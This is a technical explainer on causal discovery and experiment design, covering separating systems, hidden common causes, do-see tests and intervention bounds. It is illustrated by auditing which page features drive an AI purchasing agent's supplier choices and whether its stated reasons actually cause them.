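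*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses a numerical score instead of a choice. The method hides many parts of an input at once and records how the model's score changes. It assumes that a small number of terms explain the score, each involving a few parts, such as "never" and "fails" in "Her acting never fails to impress". Each pattern of hidden parts mixes many possible terms together. The method shifts these patterns in a planned way so that each term changes sign in its own sequence, which identifies the parts involved.

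Earlier methods for finding interactions stopped at about 20 inputs, while SPEX can handle about 1,000. With the researchers' settings, 1,000 inputs take roughly 38,000 queries, which can all run in parallel. This is far more than a halving search needs, but the results include interactions and their strengths. SPEX suits agents that report a probability for each supplier, because a 10-point shift then shows up without hundreds of repeats.

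### Changing one variable at a time

The halving search sets hundreds of factors at once, so an auditor who can change only one thing at a time on a live marketplace can't use it. The variables in a marketplace also influence one another. For example, a price cut can change a product's position on the page. *Causal Bandits without Graph Learning* (Konobeev, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2023) shows that these influences can help the search for relevant factors.

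In the basic version, the outcome has a single direct cause. The auditor picks a variable at random, sets it, and records which other variables change and whether the outcome changes. If the outcome changes, the direct cause must be that variable or something it influences, so the auditor discards everything else. If the outcome does not change, the auditor discards the variable and everything it influences. The auditor then repeats the process with the remaining candidates.

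The expected number of variables the auditor must set is

E[N] = Σ_X 1 / |(A(P) △ A(X)) ∪ {X}|.

P is the direct cause, A(X) is the set containing X and all its direct and indirect causes, and △ gives the variables in exactly one of the two sets. A variable that influences P or X but not both separates them when the auditor sets it. The auditor therefore has to test X only if X comes before all such variables in a random order. Each fraction in the sum is the probability that this happens.

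| How about 1,000 variables influence one another | Direct cause of the outcome | Expected number of variables set |
|---|---|---|
| In a single chain | the last in the chain | 7.5 |
| In a branching tree, each variable influencing two others | the root of the tree | 136 |
| Not at all | any one of them | 500 |
| One variable influences all the others separately | that variable | 1,000 |

In the last case, setting the central variable changes everything, so the auditor still has to test each of the other variables before ruling it out. Konobeev and colleagues prove that the number of interventions grows logarithmically for chains, polylogarithmically for sufficiently dense random graphs, and as n/log n for trees. They also prove that no other method that sets one variable at a time can improve on the formula.

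These figures count variables, and each variable may need many runs. The method also assumes that setting a variable has a noticeable effect on everything downstream. In the researchers' simulations, each variable copied the one before it with probability 0.9 and otherwise took a random value. At that rate, changing one variable shifts a variable ten links away by 35 percentage points, but a variable fifty links away by only half a point. The figure of 7.5 for a chain of 1,000 is therefore unrealistic unless each variable almost always copies the one before it.

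If the outcome has several direct causes, the auditor repeats the search while holding fixed the causes already found. The auditor must then set several variables together and try different combinations of the known causes, so the number of interventions again grows exponentially.

### When the best action is enough

A seller who wants the agent to choose Alder may not care why it does so. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2026) proves that finding the direct causes can conflict with minimizing *regret*, the reward lost by not taking the best action from the start.

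In their example, every variable is 0 unless someone sets it, and k variables control all the rest. The experimenter can set only k variables at a time. Setting the k controlling variables to 1 earns a reward of 1, but it also turns every other variable to 1, so the experimenter cannot tell from this action which variables produced the reward. Finding out requires setting other groups of k variables, which earns no reward.

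If the seller can set every factor on the page, a simple alternative is to test random pages. Suppose three two-valued factors determine the agent's choice. On average, one random page in eight has the best combination of the three, whatever the other 997 factors are. Over 10,000 orders, the researchers' method would draw 37 random pages and gradually favour those that sell most. The chance that at least one of the 37 has the best combination is more than 99%. Apart from logarithmic factors, the worst-case regret grows no faster than if the seller had known the three causes from the beginning.

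In simulations with eight variables and one direct cause, practical versions of this approach had less than a twentieth of the regret of the method that finds the cause first. The researchers describe their example as deliberately extreme. If the other variables sometimes change on their own while the seller uses the best page, the seller gradually learns from the sales records which ones do not matter, and the conflict weakens.

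## When factors influence one another: experiments needed for the whole graph

A company may need to know more than the direct causes of its agent's choices. Suppose the purchasing agent looks up Alder's price with a tool and writes a message about it for a second model, which places the order. The message is favourable in 90% of runs when the quote is low and in 20% when it is high. The second model picks Alder in 80% of runs after a favourable message and in 30% after an unfavourable one, whatever the quote was.

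If the auditor randomises both the quote and the message, the message changes Alder's share by 50 percentage points and the quote has no effect, because it is not a direct cause of the choice. But if the tool starts returning wrong prices, Alder's share can still change by 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 points, because the quote changes the message. To predict this, the company needs both the arrow from the quote to the message and the arrow from the message to the choice.

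The same applies to the fifteen factors if the platform's software uses some of them to set others, for example by awarding its badge partly on the number of reviews. Finding every arrow among the sixteen variables (the fifteen factors and the decision) takes several experiments. The classic results on how many experiments are needed assume no hidden common causes, no feedback loops, faithfulness, and unlimited runs of each experiment.

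### What an experiment reveals about two variables

Eberhardt and colleagues work out the number of experiments needed by looking at pairs of variables. Two variables are *linked* if an arrow runs between them in either direction. Any experiment has four possibilities for the number of reviews and the badge.

| What the auditor sets | What the auditor learns about the pair |
|---|---|
| Reviews only | Whether reviews directly influence the badge |
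| Badge only | Whether the badge directly influences reviews |
| Neither | Whether the two are linked, but often not in which direction |
| Both | Nothing |

If the auditor sets only the reviews and the badge does not change, the badge might still influence the reviews, or the two might be unlinked. The auditor can tell these cases apart by setting only the badge or by setting neither. Each pair therefore needs two different experiments from the first three rows, at least one of which must set exactly one of the two variables.

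An auditor who sets one variable per experiment needs N − 1 experiments for N variables. The purchasing agent has 16 variables, counting its 15 factors and the decision, so the auditor needs 15 experiments. These can set each factor once and never set the decision. For any two factors, one experiment then sets the first and another sets the second. For a factor and the decision, one experiment sets the factor and the other fourteen set neither.

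Fourteen experiments may not be enough. Suppose every pair of variables is linked, and each variable the auditor sets turns out to be an effect of all those not yet set. After fourteen experiments, the auditor still has two variables left to set, and the results don't show which of them influences the other. This can happen even if the auditor chooses each experiment based on earlier results.

### Numbering the variables in binary

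The auditor needs far fewer experiments if they can set many variables at once. They can number the decision 0, keep the factors' numbers from 1 to 15, and write each number with four binary digits. The decision is 0000, price is 0001, the number of reviews is 0011, the badge is 0110 and the notice about the manager is 1111. Each digit position defines one experiment, in which the auditor randomises every variable that has a 1 in that position.

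| Experiment | Factors the auditor randomises |
|---|---|
| First digit | 8 to 15 |
| Second digit | 4 to 7 and 12 to 15 |
| Third digit | 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14, 15 |
| Fourth digit | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 |
| Observation | none |

Two different numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, some experiment sets exactly one of them. Mathematicians call a collection of sets with this property a *separating system*. The reviews (0011) and the badge (0110), for example, differ in the second and fourth digits. The second experiment sets the badge but not the reviews, and the fourth sets the reviews but not the badge, so together they show whether either one influences the other.

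The exception is the notice about the manager, which has the number 1111. The auditor sets it in all four experiments, so they can't show whether anything influences it. The fifth experiment, in which the auditor only observes, can. In general, ⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1 experiments are enough for N variables, where the brackets mean rounding down. With fifteen variables, four experiments would be enough because no variable would need the number 1111. Four are also enough here if the auditor already knows that none of the other variables influences the notice, for example because the company's own software adds it to every order. The auditor never has to force the agent's choice, because the decision has the number 0.

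The method is hard to improve on when every pair of variables is linked. Each experiment divides the variables into those the auditor sets and those left free, and in the worst case it reveals no directions within either group. With sixteen variables, one group has at least eight. After the second experiment, the directions within some group of at least four can still be unknown, and after the third, within a group of at least two, so a fourth experiment is needed.

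### When the auditor can set only a few variables

The binary design sets eight variables at a time, which may be impractical if each one requires the platform's cooperation. For experiments that set at most k variables, where k is less than half of N, Eberhardt and colleagues give the formula

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂ k.

For sixteen variables and k = 4, this is 3 + 4 = 7 experiments. The auditor divides the variables into four groups of four and sets three of the groups in turn. These three experiments settle all pairs that span two groups. To settle the pairs within a group, the auditor gives each of its four variables a two-bit binary number and runs one experiment per bit, setting the two variables whose bit is 1. Two groups can share these experiments without exceeding the limit of four variables per experiment, so all four groups need four more experiments.

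Eberhardt and colleagues state that this number is also necessary in the worst case, but six experiments are enough in this example. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2013), in *Experiment Selection for Causal Discovery*, connected the choice of experiments to constructions that mathematicians already had for separating systems. Shanmugam, Kocaoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Causal Graphs with Small Interventions*, give a bound based on these:

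(⌈N/k⌉ − 1) × ⌈log N / log ⌈N/k⌉⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For sixteen variables and k = 4, it is 3 × 2 = 6. The design resembles the binary one but uses base four, in which each number from 0 to 15 has two digits between 0 and 3. There is one experiment for each place and each digit other than 0. Three experiments set factors 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15, and three set factors 1, 5, 9, 13, then 2, 6, 10, 14, then 3, 7, 11, 15. No variable is set in all six, so the auditor does not need a separate experiment that only observes.

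Five experiments would be too few. To separate every pair of variables, each variable must appear in a different set of experiments. At most one variable can appear in no experiments, and at most five can appear in exactly one, so the other ten must each appear in at least two. That requires at least 5 + 20 = 25 places, but five experiments of four variables have only 20.

Shanmugam and colleagues also proved that if every pair is linked, any sequential design that follows fixed rules needs a full separating system in the worst case. The minimum of six therefore applies to these designs too.

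### What existing records already settle

On a real page, most pairs of features are probably not linked, and the company's logs may show which ones are. The logs can also show the direction of some links. Suppose price and the number of reviews are independent across all products, but both are linked to page position. If price and the number of reviews are dependent among products in the same position, position must be an effect of both.

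Some directions then follow from others. If price influences position, position is linked to the badge, and price is not linked to the badge, then position must influence the badge. Otherwise position would be an effect of both price and the badge, and we would have found this in the logs in the same way.

These deductions help least in a *clique*, a group of variables in which every pair is linked. *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery* (Eberhardt, 2008) therefore conjectures that the number of experiments needed depends only on the largest clique whose link directions the observational data do not determine. If this clique has c variables, ⌈log₂ c⌉ experiments should be enough, and in the worst case necessary. In one of the paper's examples, observational data reduce the possible graphs on five variables from 29,281 to 12. The largest such clique has three variables, so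 two experiments are enough.

Hauser and Bühlmann (2013), in *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models From Interventional Data*, proved the conjecture by colouring the variables so that no two linked variables have the same colour. The links that observational data leave undirected always form a *chordal* network, in which every ring of four or more variables has a shortcut across it. A chordal network never needs more colours than its largest clique has members, though some other networks do. The auditor then assigns binary numbers to the colours instead of to the individual variables. Variables with the same colour can share a number because there is no arrow between them to find.

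Some graphs need far fewer experiments. If the sixteen variables form a chain, in which each is linked only to the next, two colours are enough, so a single experiment that sets alternate variables reveals the direction of all fifteen links. If the largest clique has four variables, two experiments are enough.

Not all prior knowledge has this effect. Eberhardt describes five variables in a ring, each known to be linked to its two neighbours, but with no known directions. The largest clique has two members, so the formula would give one experiment. But no single experiment can set exactly one variable in every linked pair, because in a ring of five some two neighbours must be both set or both left alone. Complete observational data would never leave such a ring entirely undirected. An auditor who learned about the links from the platform's documentation might face this problem, and would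 have to observe the variables first or run another experiment.

### Time order

Causes come before their effects, so an auditor who knows the order in which the variables took their values knows the direction of every link. Observational data show which variables are linked, so the auditor needs no interventions.

In the example with the price tool, the agent's log records the quote, then the message, then the order. Among runs with the same message, the quote and the choice are independent, so there is no direct arrow between them. The quote and the message are dependent, and so are the message and the choice. The log is therefore enough to determine the whole graph if there are no hidden common causes. If urgent orders made the agent write more favourable messages and also made the second model more likely to pick Alder, the message and the choice could be correlated in the log even if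 the second model never read the message.

Time order helps less with the product page, because the agent sees its twelve features all at once. We know only that they come after the two instructions and the notice about the manager, and before the choice. Working out the arrows among the twelve features takes up to ⌊log₂ 12⌋ + 1 = 4 experiments, or fewer if the logs show that only small groups of the features are linked.

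The platform's records might show when each feature last changed, but these times can mislead. Suppose the platform awards badges at nine o'clock using the latest reviews, and updates the review count on the page at noon. The badge then appears to come first, although the reviews caused it. The auditor needs to know when the platform's software used each value, which may differ from when the page displayed it.

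### Choosing each experiment after seeing the last

A sequential design can save many experiments when few variables are linked and the auditor can set only one at a time. Suppose observational data show that 1,000 variables form a chain but leave every direction open. The arrows must all lead away from a single starting variable, because two arrows meeting at one variable would have been visible in the data. Setting the middle variable shows which half contains the start, and repeating this on the remaining half finds it in at most ten interventions. An auditor who chooses all the targets in advance has to set at least one end of every link, which takes 500 interventions.

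*Verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (Choo, Shiragur and Bhattacharyya, 2022) extends this halving search to any graph. It replaces the middle variable with a *separator*, a group of variables whose removal breaks the network into pieces with no links between them. Every chordal network has a separator that is a clique and leaves no piece with more than half of the variables.

The algorithm sets each variable in the separator, one at a time, and works out all the link directions that the results imply. It then finds a separator in each piece that still has undirected links and repeats. Each round cuts the pieces to at most half their size, so about log₂ n rounds are enough for n variables.

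Choo and colleagues bound the number of interventions in each round by comparing their search with ν, the fewest single-variable interventions that would confirm a correct guess of the true graph. Even confirming a graph requires setting at least half the variables in any undirected clique, rounded down. Each round of the search therefore takes at most 2ν interventions, and the whole search takes at most about 2ν log₂ n. No search can guarantee a much better ratio to ν in general, because a chain takes about log₂ n interventions to search and only one to confirm.

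This guarantee is useful for large, sparse graphs but helps little with sixteen variables. Here log₂ n is 4, so the limit is 8ν, which is eight interventions if ν is 1 and sixteen if ν is 2. The second limit is no help, because setting the variables one by one never takes more than fifteen. The algorithm may still do well in practice. In simulations on random graphs, it used about as many interventions as the best earlier methods and sometimes ran ten times faster.

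A fully sequential design also takes longer, because the auditor has to analyse each experiment before starting the next. *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery* (Choo and Shiragur, 2023) studies designs with a limited number of rounds, in which all the experiments in a round can run at the same time. With r rounds, the number of interventions is at most proportional to r × n^(1/r) × ν, for r up to log₂ n. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a chain of 1,000 variables is 1,000 interventions with one round, 63 with two, 30 with three and 20 with ten. Most of the saving comes from adding the second round, so an auditor with a deadline can run a broad first batch and then a more focused one.

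### Random designs and typical graphs

The worst-case bounds assume the graph that requires the most experiments under the auditor's design. If the auditor chooses the experiments at random, no single graph is the worst case every time, so the average number of experiments falls.

Choo and colleagues list a result of this kind for setting one variable at a time, an average of 2N/3 − 1/3 experiments, or about 10.3 for sixteen variables instead of 15. In a network where every pair is linked, setting a random variable shows which of the others come before it in the causal order and which come after. This splits the others into two smaller groups, and the auditor can skip any variable left alone in its group. However lucky the choices, the auditor must set at least one of each pair of neighbours in the causal order, and therefore at least half of the variables. Shanmugam and colleagues prove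 that the same minimum applies when each experiment sets several variables, so an auditor who can set up to four of the sixteen at a time needs at least two experiments for this network.

The gain is greater when an experiment can set any number of variables. Hu, Li and Vetta (2014) prove in *Randomized Experimental Design for Causal Graph Discovery* that the average number of experiments then grows only as fast as log log n, even for the hardest graphs. For 65,536 variables, log₂ n is 16 and log₂ log₂ n is 4, although the result leaves out a constant factor. If the graph is random, with each pair of variables equally likely to be linked, the average does not grow with n.

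Another way to reduce the number of experiments is to accept some mistakes. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) examines an experimenter who sets a random selection of variables, one at a time, then finds the causal order that best fits the results. The paper measures the share of true arrows that point the wrong way in this order. It builds on *Deriving Causal Order from Single-Variable Interventions* (Chevalley, Schwab and Mehrjou, 2024), which bounded the expected number of such mistakes.

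If a fixed fraction of all pairs are linked, the share of wrong arrows shrinks towards zero as the graph grows. With 1,000 variables, 40% of pairs linked and a 50% chance of setting each variable, the formulas imply that at most about 0.3% of arrows are wrong on average. In a graph this dense, each variable the experimenter doesn't set has many links to variables they did set, and those links largely determine its place in the order.

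If each variable still has only a few links as the number of variables grows, the share of wrong arrows need not shrink on average, but it varies less from one graph to another. In networks where a few variables have very many links, the variation shrinks only if these hubs are not too dominant. Simulations with up to 2,000 variables broadly agreed with these predictions.

The result holds even when there are hidden common causes, but only if every intervention detectably affects the variables it influences. It also concerns large graphs, while the purchasing agent has sixteen variables and probably few links among them. An auditor of that agent should not expect random interventions on half the factors to reveal nearly all the directions.

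### The cost in runs

Eberhardt and colleagues describe their bounds as "combinatorial rather than statistical". In practice, an auditor has to decide from a limited number of runs whether two variables are dependent, and will sometimes be wrong.

The earlier sample-size formula gives a rough estimate of how many runs are needed. Sixteen variables have 240 possible arrows, counting both directions. After correcting for that many tests, each experiment needs about 2,070 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. At that rate, the five experiments of the binary design take about 10,400 runs, the six experiments on four variables take 12,400, and the fifteen experiments on single variables take 31,000. Setting many variables at once therefore reduces the total number of runs as well as the number of experiments.

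These figures are probably too low, because they cover only the work of finding which variables respond when the auditor sets a factor. To tell a direct effect from an indirect one, the auditor also has to compare runs that agree on the variables in between. Comparing runs that agree on all fourteen other variables would divide the data into 16,384 groups, most of them empty. Practical algorithms start by holding one or two variables constant, which needs less data, but an early mistake can lead to more mistakes later.

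Choosing experiments carefully may not help at all when each one has few samples. Hauser and Bühlmann simulated 1,000 random graphs for each of four sizes, from 10 to 40 variables. With unlimited data, their method for setting many variables at once needed the fewest experiments. The advantage shrank when the algorithms had to estimate the graph from samples. For 30 variables and 5,000 samples per experiment, well-chosen targets did better than random ones. With 500 samples, they did no better than targets picked at random from the variables that still had undirected links, and with 50, they did no better than completely random targets.

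An auditor with a few hundred runs per experiment would therefore probably gain more from extra runs than from a better choice of targets. The simulations also used simple linear equations and strong interventions. A badge that shifts an agent's choice by a few points would be harder to detect.

### Language models as experimenters

An auditor might want an AI agent to plan these experiments. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) tested how well language models do this on small artificial systems with four to seven variables. Each model received a table of 15 to 50 observations. It could then set one variable at a time, receiving 10 to 25 new samples per intervention, before submitting a graph. The benchmark had six levels of difficulty, with eight graphs each.

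The researchers compared the models with the PC algorithm, a standard method that finds links by testing for conditional independence. They added a simple rule for choosing interventions: set the variable with the most undirected links, see which of its neighbours change, and repeat. The main score combines the share of submitted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found.

| Method | Score | Submitted arrows that were correct | True arrows found |
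|---|---|---|---|
| PC algorithm with chosen interventions | 42.7% | 66.9% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.7% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 36.3% | 19.3% |
| Random graphs, ignoring the data | 23.6% | 35.0% | 25.0% |

Random graphs score this high because 43% to 83% of the pairs in the true graphs were linked, which made many guesses right by chance. GPT-5.4 did no better than these guesses. Interventions raised the PC algorithm's score from 13.6% to 42.7%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher without interventions, at 36.1%, than with them. Giving the models tools for calculating correlations and testing independence did not improve their scores. With the tools, they ran more tests, made fewer interventions and left more links undirected.

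The results also show that methods can fall far short of the theory when data are limited. Every budget allowed at least as many interventions as an ideal experimenter with unlimited data would need to direct all the arrows, but the best method found only a third of the arrows. On the two levels with the least data, the PC algorithm's rule treated a neighbour as affected if its average moved by more than 0.5. With 15 observations, 10 new samples and the benchmark's noise, the standard error of that comparison is at least 0.5, so chance would move about a third of unaffected neighbours past the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than the algorithm on both levels.

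Deb and colleagues tested only these two models, with one style of prompt, and both developers have since released much stronger models. The benchmark also gave the models only a few statistical tools. An agent that can write and run its own code could use the PC algorithm, and would then need judgement mainly to choose the variables and decide how many runs to use for each experiment.

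## Hidden common causes

The results on whole graphs assume that no unrecorded variable influences two recorded ones, and an auditor of an AI agent can rarely be sure of this. The developer may be testing two versions of the agent's system prompt (standing instructions that the auditor never sees). The marketplace may use a profile of each customer both to arrange the page and to tell the agent what the customer usually buys. The agent's internal state may affect both its stated reason and its choice.

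Suppose that in half of its runs, the purchasing agent's internal state favours Alder before the agent writes anything. In those runs, the agent has a 90% chance of writing that Alder is better value and, independently, a 90% chance of picking Alder. In the other runs, both chances are 10%. In the log, the agent picks Alder in 82% of the runs in which it praised Alder and in 18% of the rest, so the stated reason seems to drive the choice. But if the auditor's software replaces the reason with a randomly chosen one before the agent picks, the agent picks Alder in 50% of runs, whether or not the new reason praises Alder.

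### When hidden causes matter

Hidden common causes don't bias the results when the auditor sets every factor in question at random, because nothing hidden can then influence the factors. A system prompt that stays the same in every run can't make two variables rise and fall together either, although the results may not hold for an agent with a different prompt.

Hidden common causes become a problem when the auditor has to leave some variables unrandomised. On a live marketplace, the auditor may be able to observe the suppliers' ratings but not change them. The auditor may also want to know what influences an intermediate step, such as the message that one model writes for another, and randomising that step would remove those influences.

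Hidden causes also prevent the auditor from finding arrows by elimination. If the number of reviews and the badge are linked, but changing the number of reviews doesn't affect the badge, the badge may influence that number, or a hidden variable, such as the supplier's marketing budget, may influence both.

| True relation | Auditor sets neither | Auditor sets only reviews | Auditor sets only the badge |
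|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews influence the badge | dependent | dependent | independent |
| The badge influences reviews | dependent | independent | dependent |
| A hidden variable influences both | dependent | independent | independent |

The last two rows differ only in the last column, so the auditor needs one experiment that sets the reviews and leaves the badge free, and another that does the reverse. A collection of experiments that does this for every pair of variables is *strongly separating*. *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (Addanki, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2020) proves that no other collection is guaranteed to find all the direct and indirect causes by testing for independence. The binary design for sixteen variables is not strongly separating, because the only experiment that sets the price (0001) also sets the reviews (0011).

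### Direct and indirect causes

Kocaoglu and colleagues repair the binary design by running two experiments for each digit, one that sets every variable whose label has a 1 in that position and one that sets every variable whose label has a 0. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for any two variables there is an experiment that sets the first but not the second, and another that sets the second but not the first. This takes at most 2⌈log₂ n⌉ experiments for n variables, or eight for the sixteen in the purchasing example. The auditor doesn't have to force the agent's choice, because the choice comes after the factors and cannot influence them.

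The auditor records which free variables respond to which set variables in each experiment, then combines the results. If the quote changes the message in one experiment and the message changes the choice in another, the quote is an indirect cause of the choice. This works even if hidden variables influence all three, because setting a variable stops hidden variables from influencing it.

The auditor needs six experiments rather than eight. Addanki and colleagues point out that if two variables take part in the same number of experiments, but not in exactly the same ones, each takes part in at least one without the other. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six experiments, so each of the sixteen variables can have its own set of three. Five experiments are too few, because they provide at most ten sets of which none contains another.

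| Design for sixteen variables | Experiments | Experiments that set each variable | Total settings to arrange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two per binary digit | 8 | 4 | 64 |
| A different group of three for each variable | 6 | 3 | 48 |
| A different pair for each variable | 7 | 2 | 32 |
| One variable at a time | 16 | 1 | 16 |

The last column matters if each setting requires the platform's cooperation, because seven experiments then cost half as much as eight. If some variables are more expensive to set than others, the auditor should set the expensive ones in the fewest experiments. Addanki and colleagues give a fast method for designing such experiments at no more than twice the minimum cost, if the auditor can run a fairly large number of them.

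### Separating direct links from indirect ones

The simple way to find the direct links is still to set every variable but one in each experiment. This takes n experiments, or sixteen for the purchasing agent, and needs no earlier stage.

Knowing the indirect causes can reduce the number of experiments. Kocaoglu and colleagues sort the variables into layers, so that every variable comes after all of its causes. For each layer after the first, the auditor runs one experiment that sets every variable in the earlier layers. Each variable in that layer then responds only to its direct causes, because the auditor has set all of them. This takes as many experiments as there are arrows in the longest chain. If the longest chain in the purchasing example runs from reviews to badge to position to choice, three experiments are enough, and the eight from the binary design bring the total to eleven.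 If all sixteen variables form a single chain, the total is 8 + 15 = 23, and the simple method is better.

For large graphs with long chains, they offer a randomised method. Suppose reviews influence the badge and the badge influences position. The auditor can see that reviews affect position, but the whole effect could pass through the badge. If reviews still affect position when the auditor sets the badge at random, there must be another route. If the effect remains once the auditor has set every variable in between, that route must be a direct arrow. The auditor doesn't know which variables lie in between, so in each round the auditor sets a large random selection of variables and repeats the search for direct and indirect causes.

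Let d be larger than the number of direct causes of any variable. If each round sets each variable with probability 1 − 1/d, it reveals any given arrow with probability at least 1/(4d). For n variables, the number of experiments needed to find all the arrows grows as d log² n, far slower than n when d is small. But the constants are large. For sixteen variables and d = 4, the theorem requires more than 1,000 experiments for a 94% chance of success. The theorem improves on the simple method only for graphs with many thousands of variables.

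### Locating the hidden causes

Once the auditor knows the arrows, they still have to find which pairs of variables share a hidden cause. This is easier for pairs with no arrow between them. For such a pair, the auditor sets all the direct causes of both variables and leaves the two variables free. If the two are still dependent, something hidden must influence both.

One experiment can test many pairs if no arrow connects any two variables in the group. If the platform's twelve page features do not influence one another, one experiment that leaves all twelve free tests all 66 pairs. Kocaoglu and colleagues prove that a number of groups proportional to d² log n is enough to cover every unlinked pair, where d is now the largest total number of arrows into and out of any one variable.

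Some graphs don't allow much grouping. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph*, prove that a graph with n variables may require up to n²/4 experiments, or 64 for sixteen variables. In the worst case, the variables form two sets of eight, with arrows between all the members of each set and none between the sets. A group can then contain only one variable from each set, so the auditor has to test the 64 pairs one by one.

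### The do-see test

The method for unlinked pairs fails when one variable influences the other, because the two will be dependent whether or not they share a hidden cause. Setting the influenced variable would remove the other variable's effect on it, but it would also remove the hidden influence that the auditor is looking for.

Kocaoglu and colleagues therefore use a *do-see test*, which compares P(y | x), the probability of y in runs where x happened by itself, with P(y | do(x)), the probability in runs where the auditor set x. The two probabilities are equal if x influences y and nothing else connects them, but they differ if a hidden variable influences both, unless its effects happen to cancel out exactly.

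For example, suppose half of the orders are urgent, but the log doesn't record which ones. The quote is the same in every run. The first model writes the second a favourable message for 80% of urgent orders and 20% of the others. Urgency also makes the second model more likely to pick Alder.

| Second model picks Alder | Favourable message | Unfavourable message |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent orders | 90% | 40% |
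| Other orders | 70% | 20% |
| All orders, message set by the auditor | 80% | 30% |
| All orders, message as the first model wrote it | 86% | 24% |

The third row averages the first two equally, which gives 80%. In the fourth row, 80% of the favourable messages come from urgent orders, so the share is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86%. The message influences the choice by 50 percentage points, but the difference in the log is 62 points. The gap between 86% and 80% reveals the hidden cause. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 615 favourable messages of each kind, set and observed, so the do-see test can take more runs than finding the arrow did.

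A recorded common cause would produce the same kind of gap. If both models saw the quote and the quote varied, favourable messages would come mostly from runs with low quotes, and the second model might pick Alder because of the quote. The auditor therefore has to set the direct causes of both variables during the test, except for the variable being tested.

Several arrows can share the same pair of experiments if no arrow connects the ends of one to the ends of another. In a chain of sixteen variables, the auditor can test every third arrow together, so three pairs of experiments cover all fifteen arrows. In general, 4d² experiments are enough for any number of variables.

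Adding up the stages, the randomised method finds the whole graph, including the hidden causes, with a number of experiments of order

d log² n + d² log n.

The simple alternative is to run every experiment that leaves one or two variables free. That takes 16 + 120 = 136 experiments for the purchasing example, and roughly n²/2 for large n. Both methods treat each hidden variable as influencing exactly two recorded ones. A hidden system prompt that influenced the agent's shortlist, stated reason and choice would therefore look the same in these pairwise tests as three separate hidden variables, one for each pair.

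### Testing a stated reason

An auditor who cares about only one pair needs far fewer experiments, and two are enough for the agent's stated reason and its choice. The auditor keeps the page and the instructions fixed in both. In the first experiment, the agent writes its own reason, and in the second, the auditor's software inserts one at random. The second experiment shows whether the reason influences the choice, and comparing the two experiments shows whether something hidden influences both the reason and the choice. In the example with the internal state, the auditor would find 82% and 18% in the first experiment and 50% and 50% in the second.

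The inserted reasons should come from the agent's own earlier runs on the same page, because text in an unfamiliar style might affect the choice through something other than the reason it contains.

The comparison also requires the internal state to vary between runs on the same page. If the page fully determines the state, the agent gives the same reason and makes the same choice every time, and the first experiment has no variation to analyse. Such a state is part of the mechanism by which the page influences the reason and the choice, rather than a hidden common cause in the theory's sense. The second experiment would still show whether changing the reason changes the choice.

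### The cost of being unable to rule them out

An audit can require more interventions when the auditor can't rule out hidden causes, even if there are none. Suppose sixteen variables come in a fixed order, each directly influences all the later ones, and there are no hidden causes, but the auditor doesn't know this. To check whether the first variable directly influences the tenth, the auditor has to leave the tenth free and set the first, in case a hidden variable influences both.

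If the fifth variable is also free, the first may be affecting the tenth through it. The usual way to check is to compare only runs in which the fifth has the same value. But this can create a false link between the first and the tenth if a hidden variable influences both the fifth and the tenth. Among runs in which the fifth is high, those with a low first variable tend to have a high hidden one, since something else must have raised the fifth. Because the hidden variable also affects the tenth, the first appears to affect the tenth even when it doesn't.

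The auditor therefore has to set all nine earlier variables and leave the tenth free. The same check for the eleventh variable requires setting the tenth, so the two checks need separate experiments. Addanki and colleagues use this argument to prove that the number of experiments must grow in proportion to n for some graphs. In their proof, about three quarters of the variables each need a separate experiment, which means at least 12 experiments for the 16 variables here. Five experiments would be enough if the auditor could rule out hidden causes. Knowing the order in which the variables took their values doesn't help, because the argument already assumes a fixed order.

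The theorem covers methods that choose all their experiments in advance and rely on tests of independence. It leaves open whether a sequential design could do better on the same graph.

Most graphs are less difficult than this one. In the example, the fifth variable causes trouble because it influences the tenth and two arrows meet at it, one from the first variable and one from a possible hidden cause. Addanki and colleagues call such a variable a *p-collider*. More exactly, a variable is a p-collider for a pair of variables if two arrows meet at it on some path between the pair and it directly or indirectly causes at least one of them. The auditor has to set the p-colliders, but can account for other variables in the analysis by comparing runs in which they have the same values.

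If no pair has more than τ p-colliders, the direct links take a number of experiments proportional to (τ + 1) log n. Finding the hidden causes as well raises the bound to order

nτ log n + n log n,

because their method tests the linked pairs less efficiently.

This measure suits graphs with a hub. If the price influences all fifteen other variables and there are no other arrows, the d² in Kocaoglu and colleagues' bound is large because the price has fifteen arrows. But τ is zero because no two arrows point to the same variable. The largest number of p-colliders also stayed close to zero at every graph size in simulations on sparse random graphs whose arrows all run from one half of the variables to the other, with hidden causes added to 5% of pairs. The constants are again too large for sixteen variables, where the simple method of setting all but one variable is hard to improve on.

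### Learning how the variables respond

*Learning and Testing Causal Models with Interventions* (Acharya, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2018) studies how many interventions are needed to predict the result of setting any variables to any values when the graph is already known. It counts each combination of values as a separate intervention, so its numbers are not comparable with counts of experiments.

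The answer depends on how hidden causes tie variables together. Two variables belong to the same group if they share a hidden cause, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. Let ℓ be the number of variables in the largest group, d the largest number of recorded direct causes of any variable, and K the number of values each variable can take. For some graphs, the number of interventions must be at least of order

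K^(ℓd − 2) × log n.

With two values per variable and three direct causes each, the first part of the lower bound is 2 if there are no hidden causes, 16 for a group of two, 128 for a group of three and 1,024 for a group of four. The paper's method uses on the order of K^(ℓd) × (3d)^ℓ × log n interventions. The lower bound shows that exponential growth in the group size ℓ is unavoidable, but it does not exactly match the method's count.

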